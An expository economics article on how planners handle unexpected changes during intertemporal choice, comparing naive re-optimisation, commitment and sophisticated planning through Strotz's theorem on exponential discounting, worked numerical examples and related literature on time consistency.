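# Planning over time when a parameter changes unexpectedly: naive, committed and sophisticated strategies

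## What it means for a plan to be overtaken

Planning over time, which economists call intertemporal choice, means deciding now what to do at several later dates. Such plans often go out of date before the planner finishes carrying them out, for example because income drops, a price rises, an investment returns less than it used to, or the planner comes to care less about the distant future. Economists and decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a change: making a new plan from the current situation, keeping to the old plan, or foreseeing the change and allowing for it from the start.

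A planner has 120 to spend over three dates, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Savings earn no interest, no further income arrives, and the three dates matter equally. The best plan is to spend 40 at each date, and the planner spends 40 at date 0. At date 1, a completely unexpected bill for 20 falls due. Paying it leaves 60, but the plan requires 80 for dates 1 and 2.

The planner can drop the old plan and divide the 60 as well as possible between the two remaining dates. This is the naive strategy, in which the planner plans as if nothing will change and re-optimises whenever something does. Under the committed strategy, the planner follows the original plan as far as the money allows, spending 40 at date 1 as intended, so the whole loss falls on date 2. A planner who has just discovered the bill can no longer use the sophisticated strategy, which requires knowing at date 0 that the bill is coming and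 spending less than 40 from the beginning.

The labels are a little unfair. "Naive" sounds like a criticism, but it is hard to see what other strategy one would recommend to a person who has just opened the envelope. Keeping to the old plan looks perverse in that case, but much more sensible when the planner's own patience has changed and the planner expects to regret giving in.

### Why the best plan is 40/40/40

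A utility function represents a planner's preferences by assigning a number to each level of consumption, which is the amount the planner spends at a date. A higher number means a better outcome. In this example, consuming c at one date gives utility −1/c. These utilities are negative, but only comparisons between them matter. Consuming 50 is better than consuming 40 because it gives −0.02, which is higher than −0.025.

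What matters is the shape of the function. Going from 10 to 20 adds 0.05 to utility. Going from 40 to 50 adds only 0.005, a tenth as much. Extra spending is worth less the more one already spends, and economists call this diminishing marginal utility. (Marginal utility is the gain from one small extra unit of spending. For −1/c it equals 1/c².)

It follows that the planner should spend equally at each date. If the plan were 50/40/30, moving 10 from date 0 to date 2 would lose 0.005 of utility at date 0 and gain 0.0083 at date 2. Some transfer of this kind raises total utility whenever one date has more than another, so only 40/40/40 cannot be improved. The same is true for any utility function with diminishing marginal utility, provided the dates count equally and there is no interest.

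A planner often discounts the future, giving later utility less weight than present utility. A discount function gives the weight on utility at each distance in the future. It is exponential if the weight falls by the same proportion in each period, as with weights of 1, 0.81 and 0.6561, where each is 81% of the one before. The best plan now makes the weighted marginal utility, (weight)/c², equal at every date, so spending is proportional to the square root of the weight. Spending therefore falls by a tenth each period, and the 120 divides into about 44.3, 39.9 and 35.9.

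### Plans, parameters and surprises

A plan here is a path of actions for all dates, chosen at date 0. A contingent plan states what to do at each date in each circumstance, such as spending 40 at date 1 if no bill has come and some other amount if one has. A plan's parameters are the quantities that the planner treats as fixed. Income, returns and prices are environment parameters, which determine what the planner can afford. The discount function and the planner's tastes are preference parameters, which determine what the planner wants. A parameter shock is a change in one of these quantities part-way through the plan.

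Strictly speaking, a shock is unexpected only if the planner gave it zero probability. Macroeconomists call this an "MIT shock". *MIT Shocks Imply Market Incompleteness* (Mukoyama, 2020) uses Boppart, Krusell and Mitman's definition, in which people give the event zero probability and so can make no arrangement for it in advance.

Giving an event no probability can lead to a quite different outcome from giving it a very small one. Mukoyama imagines two groups of consumers who each receive 1 in every period, except that in one unusual state of the world an amount τ passes from one group to the other. If nobody has considered that state, the groups consume 1−τ and 1+τ when it occurs. If they had given it a small probability and could trade insurance against it, the group that stood to lose would have insured almost all of τ, and both groups would consume very nearly 1. As the probability shrinks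 towards zero, both amounts move even closer to 1, because the price of the insurance shrinks too. The two outcomes agree in the limit only where no such insurance is sold. Similarly, a planner who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of the bill could have insured the whole 20 at a fair price of about 0.02, whereas a planner who never thought of it had no reason to look for insurance.

### Strotz's three planners

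The best-known treatment of plans that people fail to follow is a paper by the American economist Robert Strotz in the *Review of Economic Studies* volume for 1955–56. Strotz taught economics at Northwestern University from 1947 and eventually became its president, according to SNAC's biographical entry *Strotz, Robert H. (Robert Henry)*. David Laibson, whose 1997 work set the pattern for much of the later literature, credits Strotz with being the first economist to formalise a theory of commitment.

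*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) opens with a passage from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. In the Perseus Digital Library translation, he asks his men to tie him upright to the mast with a bond he cannot break. In the lines Strotz chose, he adds that if he begs for release they "must tighten and add to my bonds". According to the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, Odysseus then strains to get free and signals frantically with his eyebrows, and the crew pull the ropes tighter until the ship is out of range.

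Strotz's problem is much like the running example. An individual has a fixed stock to consume over time, with no interest and no risk, and chooses the path that looks best today. Strotz asked whether this person, free to reconsider later, would stick to the path if all their expectations about future means and desires came true. He concluded that they generally would not, unless they discounted the future exponentially. He deliberately left out surprises such as the bill, so the planner departs from the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

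The reason lies in how people weight the future. Strotz used the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. He might give that pleasure a particular weight because the date is his birthday, and that weight would stay the same as the day approached. Or he might weight it by how far away it is, and the weight would then probably rise. Only weighting by distance in time can make a planner's later choices conflict with the earlier plan, which Strotz called the "intertemporal tussle".

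Strotz described three kinds of people who face this conflict. The spendthrift does not notice it, makes a fresh plan at each moment, and typically ends up spending more in the present than earlier plans allowed. An example is someone who resolves every month to start saving the next month. The precommitter notices the conflict and closes off future options so that later behaviour has to conform to today's wishes. Strotz admitted to doing this in a mild way himself, by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The thrifty person also notices the conflict, but cannot or does not restrict future choices. Strotz called this person's strategy consistent planning. The planner treats his or her future departures from a plan as a constraint, like the budget, and looks for the best plan among those that he or she will actually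 follow.

The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" come from Robert Pollak's 1968 work. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) matches Strotz's spendthrift, precommitter and thrifty planner to today's naive, pre-committed and sophisticated agents. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), which studies decisions about when to quit, classifies agents by whether they are aware that their preferences will shift and whether they can commit to a plan made in advance.

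Strotz's precommitter must foresee wanting to abandon the plan later. The committed strategy, as the bill example uses the term, requires no such foresight. The planner only has to keep carrying out the date-0 plan, whether out of habit, on principle or because a contract leaves no choice.

### Two kinds of foresight

The word "sophisticated" covers both foreseeing a change in the world, such as a bill or a fall in interest rates, and foreseeing a change in one's own later choices. A planner may have one ability without the other. *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021) separates the two in a model of saving and economic growth. Some agents in the model are wrong about both future prices and themselves. Others forecast prices correctly but make the same mistake about themselves, believing that they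 will stick to today's consumption plan. In the cases where the two types could be compared, correct price forecasts went with higher saving and higher long-run consumption.

Three versions of the running example pull these abilities apart. All of them start with 120, three dates, no interest and utility of −1/c.

- The bill case: the planner weights all dates equally throughout, and at date 1 a bill of 20 falls due. This is an environment shock.
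- The impatience case: there is no bill, and at date 0 the planner weights all dates equally. At date 1, the weight on date 2 relative to date 1 falls from 1 to 1/4. This is a preference shock.
- The present-bias case: there is no shock of any kind. At every date the planner gives the present a weight of 1 and each later date a weight of 1/4.

In the bill case, the planner's preferences never change, so foresight only means knowing about the bill. In the present-bias case, nothing unexpected happens in the world, but the plan can still fail because the planner's preferences change, so foresight means anticipating that change. At date 0, the planner gives dates 1 and 2 equal weight, 1/4 each, but when date 1 arrives, it gets four times the weight of date 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who sincerely intends to save for retirement but,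 whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence first.

The impatience case falls between these two. By date 1 its weights are the same as those in the present-bias case, four to one in favour of the present, but they result from an event that there was no sign of at date 0. To plan for it, the date-0 planner would have to know the event was coming and work out what a less patient person would do with the money.

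The choice of utility function also matters when studying self-knowledge. The function −1/c is the ρ = 2 case of the isoelastic family, c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), in which a higher ρ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption. Textbooks most often use the logarithm, which corresponds to ρ = 1, but Pollak proved that in a problem of this type, with a fixed stock to use up, logarithmic utility leads naive and sophisticated planners to consume identical amounts. Borissov and colleagues note that some readers mistook a naive agent in a later logarithmic model for a sophisticated one. With −1/c the two planners behave differently, so the example can show the value of self-knowledge.

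### Scoring a path

Comparing strategies requires a common measure, and raw utility totals such as −0.0917 are hard to interpret. The score of a path converts them back into amounts of consumption. It is the constant amount that the date-0 planner would rate as highly as the path itself, using date-0 weights. With equal weights, consuming s at every date gives −3/s, while a path c₀, c₁, c₂ gives −(1/c₀ + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂). Setting these equal gives

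s = 3 / (1/c₀ + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂).

The path 40/30/30, for example, scores 3/(1/40 + 1/30 + 1/30) = 32.73, slightly below its plain average of 33.33 because unevenness lowers the score. Money spent on the bill buys no consumption, so it adds nothing to the score.

When the date-0 weights are unequal, each 1/c is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of the weights replaces the 3 in the numerator. In the present-bias case the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so 40/30/30 scores 1.5/(1/40 + 1/120 + 1/120) = 36. The same consumption scores higher than it did with equal weights because this planner cares less about the two dates with lower consumption.

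The score judges every strategy by the date-0 planner's weights. In the bill case this does no harm, since the planner at date 1 has the same priorities. In the other two cases the date-1 planner would weight the remaining dates differently, and it isn't obvious why the earlier view should prevail. Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", which raises the usual difficulties of comparing different people's welfare. The researchers He and Zhou doubt that ranking the three types is meaningful, because there is no uniform criterion, and note that a sophisticated agent can end up with lower long-run utility than a naive one. Judging by date-0 weights is therefore a convention, which measures how well a strategy serves the person who made the original plan.

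## Finding out why the plan needs revising

A planner can revise a plan without being inconsistent. Strotz asked only about planners whose original expectations "are verified", and the same condition can be used to test why a plan changed. If the expectations turn out wrong, the planner has learned something, and any sensible planner would reconsider. If they turn out right and the planner still wants to change course, the planner at date 1 disagrees with the planner at date 0, and a better forecast would not have prevented the disagreement.

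One way to check for disagreement is to imagine telling the date-0 planner everything that has happened by date 1 and asking that planner to divide the remaining money between dates 1 and 2. In the running example, spending is proportional to the square root of the weight, so a date-1 planner with weights of 1 and 1/4 spends twice as much at date 1 as at date 2.

| Case | Date-0 plan | Money remaining at date 1 | Date-1 planner's division | Date-0 planner's division of the same money |
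|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 40/40/40 | 60 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Present-bias | 60/30/30 | 60 | 40/20 | 30/30 |
| Impatience | 40/40/40 | 80 | 53.3/26.7 | 40/40 |

The bill case is an example of ordinary learning. The planner was wrong about how much money there would be, but the two planners agree about what to do with the 60 that remains.

In the present-bias case, the planner spends 60 at date 0 and arrives at date 1 with the planned 60. The plan was to spend 30 at each remaining date, but the planner now wants to spend 40 and then 20. No news has arrived, so the change is due purely to inconsistency. Strotz described such a person as having a new discount function, "the old one shifted forward in time".

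The impatience case is harder to classify. Strotz's condition covers expectations about desires as well as money, and this planner did not expect to become impatient, so on a strict reading the change is a surprise. But while telling the date-0 planner about the bill would lead them to agree with the revised plan, telling them about the impatience would not. They would still divide the 80 equally, because learning that they will become impatient is not a reason to care less about date 2. The two planners disagree about the same options, and the practical problem is the same as in the present-bias case.

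Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, define a change of tastes without reference to surprise. Tastes change if, for some fixed level of first-period consumption, the earlier and later utility functions rank the possible amounts for the remaining periods differently. They restate a result that Blackorby and colleagues proved in 1973, that a plan is consistent at all prices and incomes if and only if tastes do not change in this sense. By this definition, tastes change in both the impatience case and the present-bias case.

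It also matters why the weights changed. Suppose the planner learns from a doctor at date 1 that the chance of living to date 2 is only one in four. Utility at date 2 now counts for a quarter as much, so the planner spends 53.3 and keeps 26.7, as in the impatience case. The date-0 planner would have done the same after hearing this news. Two people can therefore revise their plans identically, one because they learned a fact and the other because their preferences changed.

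### Why only exponential discounting avoids the conflict

Strotz's theorem identifies the planners who will never want to revise their earlier plans in this way. Let λ(n) be the weight on utility n periods away, with λ(0) = 1, and let u′(c) be marginal utility. Suppose the planner has a fixed stock to spend, marginal utility diminishes, and the planner spends something at every date.

The date-0 plan comes first. As in the earlier discounting example, the best plan makes weighted marginal utility equal at every date, so

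λ(t) · u′(c_t) = the same constant for every date t.

In the present-bias case, for example, the plan 60/30/30 gives 1/60² at date 0 and ¼ × 1/30² at each later date, all equal to 1/3600.

Now let the planner reconsider at date τ, with exactly as much money as the plan intended. Date t is now only t − τ periods away, so the condition becomes

λ(t − τ) · u′(c_t) = some other constant for every date t from τ onwards.

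The old plan fails this condition in the present-bias case. At date 1, a small extra amount of spending is worth 1/900 if it happens immediately and 1/3600 if it happens at date 2, so the planner brings spending forward.

For the old plan to survive, the same amounts c_t must satisfy both conditions. Dividing one by the other removes u′(c_t), which leaves the requirement that λ(t)/λ(t − τ) be the same number for every t from τ onwards. Setting t = τ shows that this number is λ(τ), because λ(0) = 1. Therefore

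λ(t) = λ(τ) · λ(t − τ).

This has to hold for every date at which the planner might reconsider, including τ = 1, where it becomes λ(t) = λ(1) · λ(t − 1). Each extra period of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, λ(1). Calling that factor k gives λ(t) = kᵗ, which is exponential discounting. Conversely, if λ(t) = kᵗ, every weight at date τ is the date-0 weight divided by k^τ, and dividing all the weights by the same number does not change the best plan.

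Strotz worked in continuous time, where the equivalent result is that the discount function must fall at a constant proportional rate. He called this the harmony case and explained it with a planner in 1956 who divides consumption between 1957 and 1958. If the relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, the planner faces the same decision both times and makes the same choice. Strotz also extended the proof to problems with several goods, more complicated constraints and utility that depends on past or future consumption, provided the present date affects the problem only through the discount function.

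The theorem concerns the shape of the discount function, so even a very impatient planner can satisfy its condition. Let the weights in the running example be 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The best plan is about 68.6, 34.3 and 17.1. At date 1 the planner has 51.4 and weights of 1 and 1/4, and divides the money into 34.3 and 17.1, as planned. The present-biased planner has the same weights at date 1, but weighted dates 1 and 2 equally when looking ahead from date 0, whereas the exponential planner already gave date 1 four times the weight of date 2.

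Strotz's champagne example shows why the theorem applies only to weights that depend on distance in time. Suppose date 2 is the planner's birthday, and utility that day counts four times as much as on other days. The best plan is 30/30/60. At date 1 the birthday still counts four times as much, so the planner divides the remaining 90 into 30 and 60 as planned. Suppose instead that the planner gives a weight of 4 to whatever is two periods ahead and 1 to anything nearer. The date-0 plan is again 30/30/60, but at date 1 the birthday is only one period away, and the planner now prefers 45/45. Nobody could tell the two planners apart from their date-0 plans. Strotz noted that economists had commonly overlooked the distinction, because it makes no difference in a theory that treats the present date as fixed.

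A government with exponential preferences can still face inconsistency, because people act on what they expect it to do later. A person spending a private stock does not have this problem.

### Fixed paths and contingent plans

Exponential planners also have to revise their plans when something unexpected happens. The exponential planner with weights of 1, 0.81 and 0.6561 first plans to spend about 44.3, 39.9 and 35.9. If the bill for 20 arrives at date 1, 55.7 remains, and the planner now spends 29.3 and 26.4. Both amounts are well below the original ones, but the planners at dates 0 and 1 agree on them, since both give date 2 a weight equal to 81% of date 1's.

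The planner had to revise because the plan was a list of amounts. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, analyse the same difficulty for a manager who controls a stock over several dates and wants to keep costs down. The manager solves the whole problem at the start, carries out the first decision, and finds that the stock differs from the forecast. Solving the problem again from the actual stock generally leads to a different second decision. They prove that the original list of decisions stays optimal if there are no disturbances. With disturbances, a rule that gives a decision for every possible stock level stays optimal from whatever level the manager reaches.

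In the running example, the rule for a planner who weights all dates equally is to spend a third of the money available at date 0, half of what is available at date 1 and all of what is available at date 2. The same rule gives 40/40/40 without a bill and 40/30/30 with one. The planner finds it by working backwards (dynamic programming). Spending everything is best at date 2. Given that, spending half is best at date 1, however much money there is, and given both, spending a third is best at date 0.

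The rule has to use the right information. If the bill arrives at date 1 but falls due at date 2, a planner who looks only at the bank balance will see 80 and spend 40, leaving 20 for date 2 after paying the bill. "Half of what remains" has to mean half of the money left after subtracting debts. Carpentier and colleagues give a more difficult example, in which the manager must keep the probability of a bad final outcome below a limit, say 5%. After an unlucky start, the probability may be well above 5%, even though the original rule met the limit when averaged over good and bad luck. A manager who imposes the 5% limit again at every date will therefore keep changing the rule. They show that the problem becomes consistent again if the manager tracks the probability distribution of the stock as well as its current level. Whether a problem counts as consistent can thus depend on the form of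 its solution, as *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) also points out.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares a policymaker, such as a central bank, that sets a whole interest-rate path at the start with one that chooses again each period as shocks arrive. Both are assumed to minimise squared deviations from a target. If each policy move takes the public by surprise and the policymaker knows how the economy responds, the fixed path equals the average path that the re-optimising policymaker can expect, at the start, to follow. The re-optimising policymaker still departs from that path in response to particular shocks. The two paths may no longer match on average if the policymaker is still learning how the economy responds, because new data then change the policymaker's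 estimates as well as the starting point for the next choice.

A contingent plan can specify what to do after each event, but it doesn't remove disagreement between planners at different dates. In the present-bias case, the date-0 planner wants to spend half of the remaining money at date 1, but the date-1 planner wants to spend two-thirds, however much remains. In the impatience case, the date-0 planner could add an instruction for becoming impatient, but it would still be to spend half.

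### Events with no probability

If the planner gave the bill zero probability, choosing the best plan at date 0 also does not settle what to do when the bill arrives. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, define a null event as one where the person is indifferent between any two courses of action that differ only if the event happens. If the bill is a null event, any response to it is equally good judged from date 0, whether the plan is to spend every penny at date 1 or half.

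Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, notes that a planner with expected-utility preferences who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule will be dynamically consistent, so what seems best at a later point also seems best from an earlier one. The reverse holds only if, from the earlier point, there was a positive probability of reaching the later one.

Working backwards gives the best action for every amount of money, including amounts the planner never expected to have, so "spend half" still works after the surprise bill. But it does not help the planner decide whether to expect another bill at date 2, which is a reasonable concern after being wrong about the first. A planner who became certain of a second bill for 20 would set aside 20 of the remaining 60 and spend 20 at each date instead of 30. Bayes' rule cannot settle the question, because it divides by the probability the planner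 originally gave to the first bill, which was zero.

Theorists have proposed ways to fill this gap. Dominiak and colleagues describe a person with a ranked list of hypotheses, who moves down the list only when the evidence rules out the current one. In their example, the person is certain that a coin will land on heads or tails, learns that it did neither, and turns to the next hypothesis, that it landed on its edge. In the bill case, the planner's list might begin with "no bills", then "one isolated bill", then "regular bills". Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a model in which people also reconsider their whole outlook after events they had thought very unlikely but not impossible.

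These models assume that the planner could have described the event beforehand. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) concludes that Bayesianism has "essentially nothing to say" about how to react to an event the planner had never thought of. A planner who meets a truly unexpected shock therefore seems to need some fresh judgement at date 1, however carefully he or she planned at date 0.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

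Economists have often run together three properties of preferences, and separating them makes it easier to see what Strotz's theorem assumes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines each of them for choices between dated payments, and built an experiment around the definitions. Consider three questions:

- Question A, today: would you rather have $100 today or $105 in a week?
- Question B, today: would you rather have $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks?
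- Question C, four weeks from now: would you rather have $100 immediately or $105 in a week?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B. The person answers both today, and only the gap between the payments matters, not how far away they both are. Time invariance requires the same answer to A and C, so the person's preferences depend on the delay from the moment of choosing, not on the calendar date. Time consistency requires the same answer to B and C, which concern the same two payments on the same two dates. Halevy's full definitions apply to all amounts and dates, and he proves that any two of the properties imply the third. In this example, if the answer to A matches the answers to both B and C, then the answers to B and C must match each other.

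Strotz's discount function depends only on distance in time, so it is time-invariant. Under time invariance, consistency and stationarity are equivalent, and either one implies exponential discounting. Without time invariance, a planner can be consistent and still violate stationarity, as the birthday planner does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example, in which someone particularly wants wine on day 10, and argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

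In the present-bias case, time invariance holds, but stationarity and consistency fail. In the impatience case, stationarity holds, because the weights at date 0 are all equal and the weights at date 1 do not violate it either, but time invariance fails, and consistency fails with it. Examining the planner's preferences at date 0 would not have revealed any problem. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) quotes a warning to this effect from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose axioms for exponential discounting rely on stationarity. He and his co-authors wrote that stationarity concerns only the ordering that guides present decisions, and does not imply that the same ordering will apply one period later.

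Millner and Heal use the distinction to correct a common claim that any group whose members discount at different rates must be inconsistent unless one member dictates. Suppose two people share a stock. One weights all dates equally, and the other gives each date a quarter of the weight of the date before. Counting both people equally gives the group weights of 1, 0.625 and about 0.53 for dates 0, 1 and 2, which are not exponential. If the group starts afresh at date 1 and again counts its members equally, the weight of date 2 is 0.625 times that of date 1, whereas at date 0 it was 0.85 times. The group is then time invariant but inconsistent. It can instead be consistent if its members' influence changes, so that at date 1 the patient person counts for 80% and the impatient person for 20%. The weight of date 2 relative to date 1 is then 0.85, as before. Millner and Heal argue that groups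 will often have good reason to prefer this, although it means giving up time invariance.

The properties are hard to observe even when separated. Halevy points out that a consistent person may answer A and B differently because the present is certain and the future is not. He adds that people who do not fully anticipate how short of cash they will be have little reason to be time invariant. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how far this problem extends when people receive information between the two choices. In a well-known 1998 study they discuss, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day. Consistent people could have produced these figures, even though they look like evidence of inconsistency.

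Suppose a person has a 20% chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who does not yet know which they will prefer should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is greater than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people do not know in advance and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack a week ahead and 20% choose it on the day. All the switching is from healthy to unhealthy, even though everyone is consistent.

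Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along a line, where each person likes an option less the further it is from his or her favourite. They prove that an observer who sees the complete ranking from the earlier date can rule out consistency only if people rank one option above another in advance and then always reverse that ranking later. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind that has found such a pattern. An observer can measure inconsistency if the choices involve something whose value to the person does not change with the news, such as money in the distant future. These limits apply mainly to outside observers, because a planner usually knows what news has arrived and so is better placed to answer the question about the date-0 self.

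### A short procedure

A planner who wants to depart from a plan can work through three questions.

1. **What has changed since date 0?** It may be something in the world, such as money, prices or returns, or it may be the planner's own preferences. If the only change is that time has passed, the plan was inconsistent from the start, and the planner can go straight to question 3.
2. **Did the plan give this change any probability?** If it did, and the plan was contingent, there should already be an instruction for it, and following that instruction is not a revision. If the plan was a fixed path, or if the change had no probability, the planner has to work out a new course of action, and should also ask what the surprise implies about later dates.
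3. **Would the date-0 planner, knowing what has happened, endorse the new course?** If so, it is an ordinary response to new circumstances. If not, there are two planners with different priorities, and the choice between them needs some further justification.

Spending alone does not reliably show whether or why a plan has been revised, because the effects of different changes can cancel out. Suppose the bill for 20 and the sudden impatience both arrive at date 1. The planner then has 60, spends 40 as originally planned, and keeps 20. Although spending matches the plan, the planner has revised it twice. The bill alone would have cut date-1 spending to 30, a change the date-0 planner would endorse. Impatience then raised it back to 40, which the date-0 planner would not endorse.

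## Replanning after the shock: the naive strategy

A planner who follows the naive strategy solves the same kind of problem each time something changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Solve the problem for all dates, using the parameter values known at date 0.
2. Carry out the plan until something changes.
3. Record what is left, after subtracting debts and anything the planner can no longer undo.
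4. Solve the problem again for the remaining dates, starting from what is left and using the new values.

In the running example, each solution takes one line. Planned spending is proportional to the square root of the weight, and the current date always has a weight of 1, so the planner should now spend

(money left) / (1 + the sum of the square roots of the weights on all later dates).

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, prove the general version of this formula for any set of discount weights and any isoelastic utility function. The fraction that the planner spends does not depend on how much money is left, so an unexpected loss changes the amount spent but not the fraction. If the planner has uncertain wages or cannot borrow, the fraction does depend on wealth, and the planner has to solve the problem separately for each level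 of wealth.

In the bill case, the formula gives 120/3 = 40 at date 0 and 60/2 = 30 at date 1. The path 40/30/30 scores 32.73, and no other division of the 60 scores higher.

In the impatience case, the new weight is 1/4, so the planner spends 80/(1 + √(1/4)) = 53.33 at date 1. The resulting path, 40/53.33/26.67, scores 36.92, while the abandoned plan scores 40.

In the present-bias case, the formula gives 120/2 = 60 at date 0 and 60/1.5 = 40 at date 1. The path 60/40/20 scores 42.35, while the intended 60/30/30 would have scored 45. (These two scores use different date-0 weights from the other cases, so it makes no sense to compare them with 32.73 or 36.92.)

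### Replanning at every date

With three dates, the planner can replan only once. To show repeated replanning, suppose the present-biased planner has 105 to spend over six dates and still gives the present a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of 1/4. Each row below shows the plan that looks best at one date.

| Plan made at | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
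| Date 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Date 1 | | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Date 2 | | | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Date 3 | | | | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Date 4 | | | | | 10 | 5 |
| Date 5 | | | | | | 5 |

The planner acts only on the first figure in each row, so actual spending is 30/25/20/15/10/5. At each date before the last, the planner intends to halve spending from the next date onwards, and then cuts it by 5. The plan made at date 4 is the first to be carried out in full, because only one date remains after it.

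Strotz drew a diagram of the same pattern, with a curve for each new plan. The person follows each curve for a short time, then reconsiders and switches to a new one. Actual behaviour consists of the first part of each plan, and these parts together use up the original stock. If the person reconsiders continuously, they follow each plan only for the instant at which they make it.

With logarithmic utility, there is a simple formula for this continuous case. Let K(τ) be the stock left at date τ, let T be the final date, and let λ(n) be the weight on utility at distance n, as before. Marginal utility is 1/c, so the best plan from date τ makes λ(t − τ)/c_t equal at every date t. Planned spending is therefore proportional to the weight. Since the plan has to use up the whole stock,

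c_t = K(τ) · λ(t − τ) / ∫ λ(n) dn, with the integral running from 0 to T − τ.

The planner follows this plan only at t = τ, where the weight λ(0) is 1. Actual spending is therefore

c_τ = K(τ) / ∫ λ(n) dn, again from 0 to T − τ.

In other words, the planner spends the remaining stock divided by the total weight on the time left.

Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, derive this rule, with an extra term for bequests, by solving a separate problem at every moment and joining the first action from each solution. They compare it with the rule for a planner bound to the date-0 plan, who at date τ spends K(τ) · λ(τ) divided by the integral of λ from τ to T. The bound planner always measures time from date 0, whereas the naive planner measures it from the current moment. If λ is exponential, both rules give the same fraction.

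Otherwise the gap can be large. Suppose the stock is 120, the horizon is ten years, and λ(n) = 1/(1 + n), so that utility a year away counts half as much as utility now. The naive planner and a planner who keeps to the original plan both begin by spending at a rate of 50 a year. After one year, the naive planner is spending at a rate of 34, compared with 25 under the original plan. After five years, the naive planner has 11 left, compared with 30 under the original plan.

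Marín-Solano and Navas also let the planner invest in risky assets. With logarithmic or other isoelastic utility, the best mix of investments does not depend on how the investor discounts the future. If such an investor suddenly became impatient, they would have to replan spending but could keep the same mix. Marín-Solano and Navas show that this result does not hold for exponential utility, in which risk aversion does not fall as people become richer.

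### What makes a naive planner spend early

Tyson (2007) gives the fullest treatment of Strotz's spendthrift in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, which lets the stock earn interest and gives the planner an income. Tyson finds the plan that looks best at a given moment and how fast the stock should be shrinking at that moment. Doing this for every moment gives an equation for the actual path. On a graph of the stock over time, the actual curve touches each momentary plan at a single point, with the same slope, and then diverges from it.

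This gives explicit formulas for the naive path under isoelastic and exponential utility, for any discount function. The logarithmic rule above is a special case. For the utility function −1/c in the running example, the square root of λ replaces λ in the integral.

Tyson concludes that more discounting of any kind tends to bring spending forward, and that a falling discount rate need not cause undersaving. Economists usually attribute a naive planner's early spending to "hyperbolic" discounting, in which the discount rate is high for the near future and falls with distance. Tyson considers a standard hyperbolic function that gives utility n periods away a weight of (1 + qn)^(−r/q), where r sets the initial discount rate and a higher q makes the rate fall faster. Raising q makes the planner spend later because it gives every future date more weight. With r = 1, the weight on utility three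 periods away is 0.05 when q is close to zero (the exponential case), 0.25 when q is 1, and 0.71 when q is 10. In another common version, present bias comes from an extra short-term discount rate added to a long-term one. Raising the extra rate lowers the weight on the future and makes the planner spend earlier.

In the running example, the exponential planner, with weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, spends 68.6, 34.3 and 17.1 and never breaks a plan. The present-biased planner spends 60, 40 and 20 and breaks one plan. The second planner therefore saves more at date 0 than the first, and saves too little only compared with what he or she intended. Strotz made a similar point in a footnote, crediting a Mr Thore, that a spendthrift might behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts the future more heavily.

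If a naive planner discounts exponentially, a higher interest rate always shifts spending towards later dates. Tyson gives an example in which the discount rate falls so steeply with distance into the future that a higher interest rate shifts some spending earlier. The example requires extreme values, and he calls it pathological, but it shows that an adviser cannot assume a better return will lead every naive saver to postpone spending.

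Another of Tyson's examples follows a worker with logarithmic utility from age 20 to 70, whose income rises and then falls. The worker has a long-term discount rate of 3%, an extra 5% for roughly the next three years, and access to a 4% return. A worker who can borrow does so at first, starts saving at about 28, and builds up a fund that peaks at about 190. A worker who cannot borrow starts saving at about 30, but the fund peaks at about 232 because there was no early debt to repay, and this worker consumes more in old age.

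Tyson also shows that plans can keep changing without discounting if the planner looks only a limited distance ahead. In the running example with equal weights, a planner who can see only one date ahead plans to spend 60 at date 0 and 60 at date 1. At date 1, the planner can also see date 2, and so splits the remaining 60 equally, with 30 for each date. Each newly visible date affects the plan like a small shock, although anyone looking at the whole calendar could have predicted it.

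### The same procedure in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists apply the naive procedure to whole economies when they study an MIT shock. The economy starts in a steady state, and everyone expects it to stay there. Then a parameter, such as a tax rate, productivity or the generosity of unemployment benefit, changes once, unexpectedly. The change may be permanent or temporary. From that moment everyone knows the parameter's whole future path, and the economist calculates how households and firms respond with perfect foresight until the economy settles down.

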